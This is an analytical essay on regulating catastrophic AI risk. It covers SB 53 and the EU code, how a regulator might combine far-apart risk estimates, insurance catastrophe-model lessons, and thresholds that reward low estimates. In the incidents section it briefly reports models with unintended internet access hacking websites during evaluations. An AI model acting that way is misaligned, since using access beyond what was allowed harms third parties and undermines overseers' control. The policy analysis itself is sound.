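California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their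 models internally.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A later auditor can then compare what a company published with what it knew. The law does not require an independent audit, so a developer can comply by stating that no outsider took part.

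*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, and it gives government bodies powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report calls SB 53 a first step and says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

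The European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties began a year later. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing it would help to assess or reduce the risk.

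The contractor gap would have been a hard case for either system. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. But it defines these incidents mainly as events such as actual harm from a catastrophic risk, or a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. A filter that was off for eleven months with no known victim probably falls outside that definition, and the developer couldn't have reported the gap before finding it.

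## Deciding with estimates that remain far apart

Estimates can stay far apart even when every modeller uses the same definitions and inputs. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* (2023) describes how Guy Carpenter compared three vendors' cyber models, using its data on 1.8 million insurance policies. For a 1-in-50-year event, the lowest estimate was $5 billion and the highest was about five times that. An insurer with such results still has to set a premium, and an AI regulator might likewise have to decide whether a company can release a product.

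Suppose three modellers put the annual chance that an AI system causes a defined catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and a regulator tolerates at most 2%. The regulator's decision depends on how it uses the three estimates.

| Choice | Result | Decision | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select one model | 0.1%, 1% or 10% | Depends on the model | The regulator can tell which model is best for this risk |
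| Take the arithmetic mean | 3.7% | Refuse | Each estimate has an equal chance of being right |
| Take the geometric mean | 1% | Allow | Each modeller is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low |
| Report the full range | 0.1% to 10% | None yet | Whoever decides has a rule for handling a range |
| Act on the highest credible estimate | 10% | Refuse | Underestimating the risk is much worse than overestimating it |

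Selecting one model makes sense if there is good technical evidence for it. Khanduri, of Tokio Marine Technologies, warns insurers against choosing a model because it is easy to use or has an attractive licence fee. He recommends testing each model against past losses and other benchmarks, then using the results to select one or to set weights for a blend of models.

The two averages are

arithmetic mean = (0.1% + 1% + 10%) / 3 = 3.7%

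geometric mean = (0.1% × 1% × 10%)^(1/3) = 1%

If exactly one modeller is right, and each is equally likely to be, the overall chance of catastrophe is 3.7%. The highest estimate contributes 3.3 percentage points of that. The geometric mean is a reasonable summary if the modellers are measuring the same thing with errors that tend to cancel. But it gives little weight to the possibility that the highest estimate is correct, and that possibility matters most to someone trying to limit expected harm.

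The regulator doesn't have to trust the modellers equally. If it gives the 10% estimate a weight of w and splits the rest between the other two, the arithmetic mean is

10% × w + 0.55% × (1 − w)

This is above 2% when w is more than about 0.15. The regulator can therefore ask whether the highest estimate has at least a 15% chance of being right, which is easier to argue about than which average to use.

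The geometric mean is also more sensitive to estimates that are too low, and the arithmetic mean to estimates that are too high. If the lowest estimate were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall from 1% to 0.2%. If the highest were 30%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 10.4% and the geometric mean to only 1.4%. A regulator that expects developers to submit estimates that are too low should be wary of the geometric mean.

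Acting on the highest estimate requires a test of which estimates are credible, or anyone with an alarming number could block a release. The highest estimate also tends to rise as more people submit estimates, even if the risk stays the same. Heitfield found that Florida's insurers charge more where hurricane models disagree, which may be a milder version of acting on the highest estimate.

A regulator can decide without a single agreed estimate by comparing the range of estimates with two limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from Britain's nuclear industry, where an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators must reduce a risk that falls between two such limits until further reductions would cost grossly more than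 they are worth. For AI, a regulator could allow a release if the whole range was below the lower limit and refuse it if the whole range was above the upper one. Otherwise, the developer would have to reduce the risk or find out why the estimates differ.

### Agreement between models that share assumptions

Khanduri describes underwriters who see two close results and a third far from them, and give the third less credibility. This is sensible only if the two close results were produced independently. Catastrophe modellers adjust their models to match the same past industry losses, so two models can agree on those losses and share a mistake.

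The value of an extra model depends on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the others. If n models have equally large errors, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.8, three models are worth 1.15 independent ones and seven are worth 1.2. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.25.

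Dependence between estimates also affects their weights. Suppose the modellers who estimated 0.1% and 1% both took their failure rate for safeguards from the same company test. Giving each estimate full weight counts that test twice. If the two share a single weight, their average of 0.55% is averaged with the 10% estimate, which raises the overall mean from 3.7% to 5.3%.

For insurers, Khanduri recommends checking models against the losses of individual companies, because a company with an unusual mix of business provides a more independent test than the industry total. The equivalent for AI would be checking an estimate against incidents or test results that the modeller did not use to build it.

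### The simulated insurance industry

When many companies rely on one model, its errors can hurt them all at once. Cundy reported research suggesting that a wider choice of catastrophe models would make insurance more stable (*Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study*). The paper behind the article, *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021), cites a survey in Bermuda in which the share of insurers and reinsurers using only one vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017.

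Heinrich and colleagues built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many separate companies follow rules and affect one another. Insurers sell cover in four regions, hold capital against large losses, buy reinsurance and go bankrupt if they can't pay. Each company relies on one of up to four risk models. These models are equally accurate, but each underestimates the risk in a different region and overestimates it in the other three.

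The researchers ran the simulation 400 times with every company using the same risk model, then 400 times each with the companies divided equally among two, three and four models. They used the same 400 sequences of catastrophes in each setting, so differences in the results came from the number of models. They repeated the exercise with companies that held half as much capital relative to their estimated risk.

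| Risk models in the industry | Events in which over 10% of companies failed, standard capital | The same, half the capital margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,212 | 22,486 |
| 2 | 3,013 | 16,137 |
| 3 | 1,981 | 12,419 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 10,323 |

With standard capital, going from one model to four cut these large failures by 63% but hardly changed the total number of bankruptcy events. When every company underestimated the risk in the same region, a catastrophe there could bankrupt more than a third of the industry. With four models, only a quarter of the companies underestimated that risk. Model diversity also halved the number of uninsured properties and left about 21% more insurers in business.

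Capital made an even bigger difference. With a single model, doubling the margin cut large failures by 81%. A regulator that can't get more models could still protect the industry by requiring a larger margin for error.

Heinrich and colleagues call their simulated world "entirely hypothetical", and they built the main advantage of diversity into it by giving each model a different blind spot. Four real models that all missed the same danger would help much less. The simulation also didn't test averaging, because no company used more than one model. Heinrich and colleagues separately expect averaging to improve an individual company's forecasts, as long as the models' errors aren't perfectly correlated.

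### Diverse methods and common standards

The insurance result doesn't transfer directly to AI developers, because one developer's mistake might be enough to cause a catastrophe, while other insurers stay in business when one fails. Suppose five developers have AI systems with the same hidden danger, and each assessment method has a 10% chance of missing it. If they all use the same method, there is a 10% chance that they all miss the danger. If each uses a different and independent method, the chance that at least one developer misses it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

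Using diverse methods helps more if several of them are applied to each system. If two independent methods each miss 10% of dangerous systems, both will miss only 1% of them. However, false alarms become more common. If each method wrongly flags 10% of safe systems, 19% of safe systems will be flagged by at least one method.

Standardising on a common method makes estimates easier to compare, and a regulator can check one method more thoroughly than ten. But requiring approval for each model can discourage variety. Cundy quotes Dickie Whitaker, head of the open-source modelling platform Oasis, as saying that the cost of getting several models approved under the EU's insurance rules, Solvency II, had put insurers off using more of them. The EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, rejected the criticism, saying that the quality of models matters as well as their number.

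Oasis offers some of both benefits by running many models on one platform, with open standards for the property data that go in and the results that come out. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority includes less widely used models in its stress tests to find insurers that depend too heavily on one vendor.

AI regulators could standardise definitions, periods and reporting formats while leaving developers a choice of method. It is too early to require a single method. According to Jackson and colleagues, the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and experts don't agree on what the state of the art is.

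### Comparing loss estimates with later losses

Experience could in principle show which estimate is closest to the true risk. Insurers have more of it than AI developers do, but they still have to be careful about what it tests.

Catastrophe modellers usually publish tools for estimating a hurricane's cost within a week or two of the storm. Guy Carpenter's historical comparison *Do Real-Time Event Loss Estimates Inform Model Fitness?* (2019) found that early estimates for US hurricanes by AIR and RMS were more often below the final loss than above it. Some omitted flooding or damaged cars. Others relied on poor early information, because surveyors can't enter every building and much of the damage is hidden. Intelligent Insurer's *The accuracy of risk models is assessed in new JLT Re report* (2018) describes a similar review of hurricanes since 2004, in which modellers did well on conventional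 storms and worse on severe or unusual ones.

Large revisions to loss estimates still happen. Schneidmiller (2025) reports that estimated losses from hailstorms in northern Italy rose from $2.2 billion to nearly $6 billion, and attributes such increases to climate change, inflation and outdated information about insured property.

A low early estimate doesn't prove that the underlying catastrophe model is wrong. Six months after Hurricane Michael hit Florida in 2018, the National Hurricane Center raised its estimate of the storm's landfall wind speed from 155 to 160 mph. A modeller who had used the original figure would have underestimated the damage even with a perfect damage curve. Guy Carpenter also points out that modellers reconstruct each past storm individually but use a systematic method to generate the thousands of storms in an event set. So a mistake in one reconstruction may not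 appear in the event set.

Comparing estimates also requires separating errors about the size of a loss from errors about its frequency. Suppose a modeller estimates that a certain kind of storm would cost $10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. If one such storm then costs $14 billion, the damage estimate was too low for that storm, but this is almost no evidence about whether 1% was right. Guy Carpenter tested the frequency of strong winds in a model by comparing how often the model produced each wind speed at Heathrow with estimates based on the weather station's records.

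### How little a few quiet years can exclude

A catastrophe that hasn't happened provides some evidence that it is rare. If events happen independently at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is

r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Dividing three by the number of years without an event gives an upper bound on the yearly rate with 95% confidence. After three years without an event, the bound is one event a year, which means a 63% chance of at least one in any given year, so three such years rule out almost nothing. It would take about 30 years without an event to rule out a rate of 10% a year, 300 to rule out 1% and 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

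The regulator with estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% would learn a little from three quiet years. The probability of three quiet years is 99.7%, 97.0% and 72.9% under the three estimates. If the regulator started with equal weights, the weight on the highest estimate would fall from 33% to 27%, and the arithmetic mean from 3.7% to 3.1%. The mean wouldn't drop below the 2% tolerance until the eleventh quiet year.

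Even that is optimistic for AI, because the rate isn't constant. Years without an event when systems were weaker provide little evidence about the next year. Pooling several developers' records helps only if their systems and safeguards are similar. Five such developers observed for three years without an event give 15 developer-years, and the upper bound is still one event in five developer-years.

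*Are catastrophe models broken?*, an opinion piece in Insurance Day, argues that the insurance market's shared view of risk tends to become too optimistic after a few years without large losses.

### Incidents, near misses and forecasts

Smaller failures happen often enough to test parts of an AI risk estimate. Suppose a developer expects 30 serious misuse attempts a year and claims that its safeguards fail in 5% of them. It should then see about 1.5 failures a year. If those figures were right, the probability of six failures in one year would be well under 1%, so a single year could discredit them. Nobody could test the developer's estimate of catastrophes that quickly.

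Such a test covers only one part of the chain. It doesn't show how many failures would lead to mass casualties, and it depends on finding the failures. For example, Anthropic found three website hacks, or about one per 47,000 occasions on which its models had unintended internet access. That rate is useful evidence about how often models with internet access misbehave during evaluations, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary use, or the chance that a hack becomes a catastrophe.

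Jackson and colleagues see an advantage here for Bayesian networks, because an analyst can update one step using incidents, benchmark results or simulated attacks and then recalculate the total. If an estimate is only a rating such as "low", outsiders can't tell which part of it an incident should change.

Forecasts with earlier deadlines can test the people who make the estimates. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

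The participants underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. The participants overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

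Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so these results don't show whose risk estimates to trust. Someone can also predict benchmark scores well and still misjudge whether a capable AI system would cause harm.

The tournament supports combining forecasts. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, although it was not clearly more accurate than extending current trends. In the regulator's case, the median is 1%, which is below the tolerance. But the median's success in forecasting hydrogen prices and test scores is weak evidence for using it when one estimate of a catastrophe's probability is a hundred times another.

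### Thresholds that reward low estimates

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting one in advance stops a company from deciding, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. They also acknowledge that if a high estimate can block a release, the company has a reason to produce a low one.

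It may not need to make any implausible claim to do so. Suppose an honest estimate is the product of five factors and comes to 5%. If the company chooses a value 20% lower for each factor, the estimate falls to

5% × 0.8⁵ = 1.6%

This is below the 2% tolerance, and each of the five choices might look reasonable by itself.

Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one of their replies, giving each factor to a different assessor. For a biological attack, separate people could estimate the chances of forming a plan, acquiring the pathogen, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Nobody would then know how low any one estimate had to be to get the combined estimate under the threshold. But each assessor would have to assume that the attackers had completed the earlier steps, or the product of the estimates could be too low even if everyone was honest.

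Koessler and colleagues also suggest that regulators make their own estimates, or require companies to use more outside assessors with varied backgrounds. These assessors help only if the company can't choose them for their leniency. Regulators may have useful intelligence about attackers and society's weak points, but companies know more about their models and how people use them. An independent estimate would still depend on some information from the company, and the regulator would need the power to demand it.

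A regulator could also penalise omissions by filling them in with high default values. Suppose a developer reports a risk of 1.2% but leaves out internal use, for which the regulator's default is 1.0 percentage point. The total becomes 2.2%, and the developer can't release. If the developer has good evidence that internal use adds only 0.3 points, it can publish the evidence and pass with 1.5%. A developer whose internal use adds more than 1.0 point would prefer to say nothing, so the default has to be near the top of the plausible range.

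The regulator could apply a similar penalty when outsiders can't check a developer's evidence. For example, it could accept 2% from a developer that lets independent reviewers examine its evidence, but only 1% from one that doesn't. A developer with an estimate of 1.5% would then have a strong reason to let the reviewers in. The gap between the two limits works as a safety margin only if it is larger than the amount by which developers typically understate their risk. In the example with five factors, the 1.6% estimate would fail the stricter limit, but a developer that chose values 30% lower would get 0.8% and pass.

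Choosing the threshold is also difficult. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the annual probability regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. That range is a thousand times as wide as the gap between the three invented estimates.

Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, because AI risk estimates are so unreliable. Companies would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. The case for relying on capability thresholds is weaker now that Anthropic says its most concrete tests no longer capture improvements in its models.

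A threshold that only informs decisions gives companies less reason to understate the risk, but it lets them proceed after crossing it. Koessler and colleagues suggest a compromise in which crossing the threshold automatically triggers some action, such as notifying the regulator or running further tests. For the three invented estimates, the regulator could require a test of whichever assumption contributes most to the gap between 10% and 0.1%, and delay the release until it had the result.
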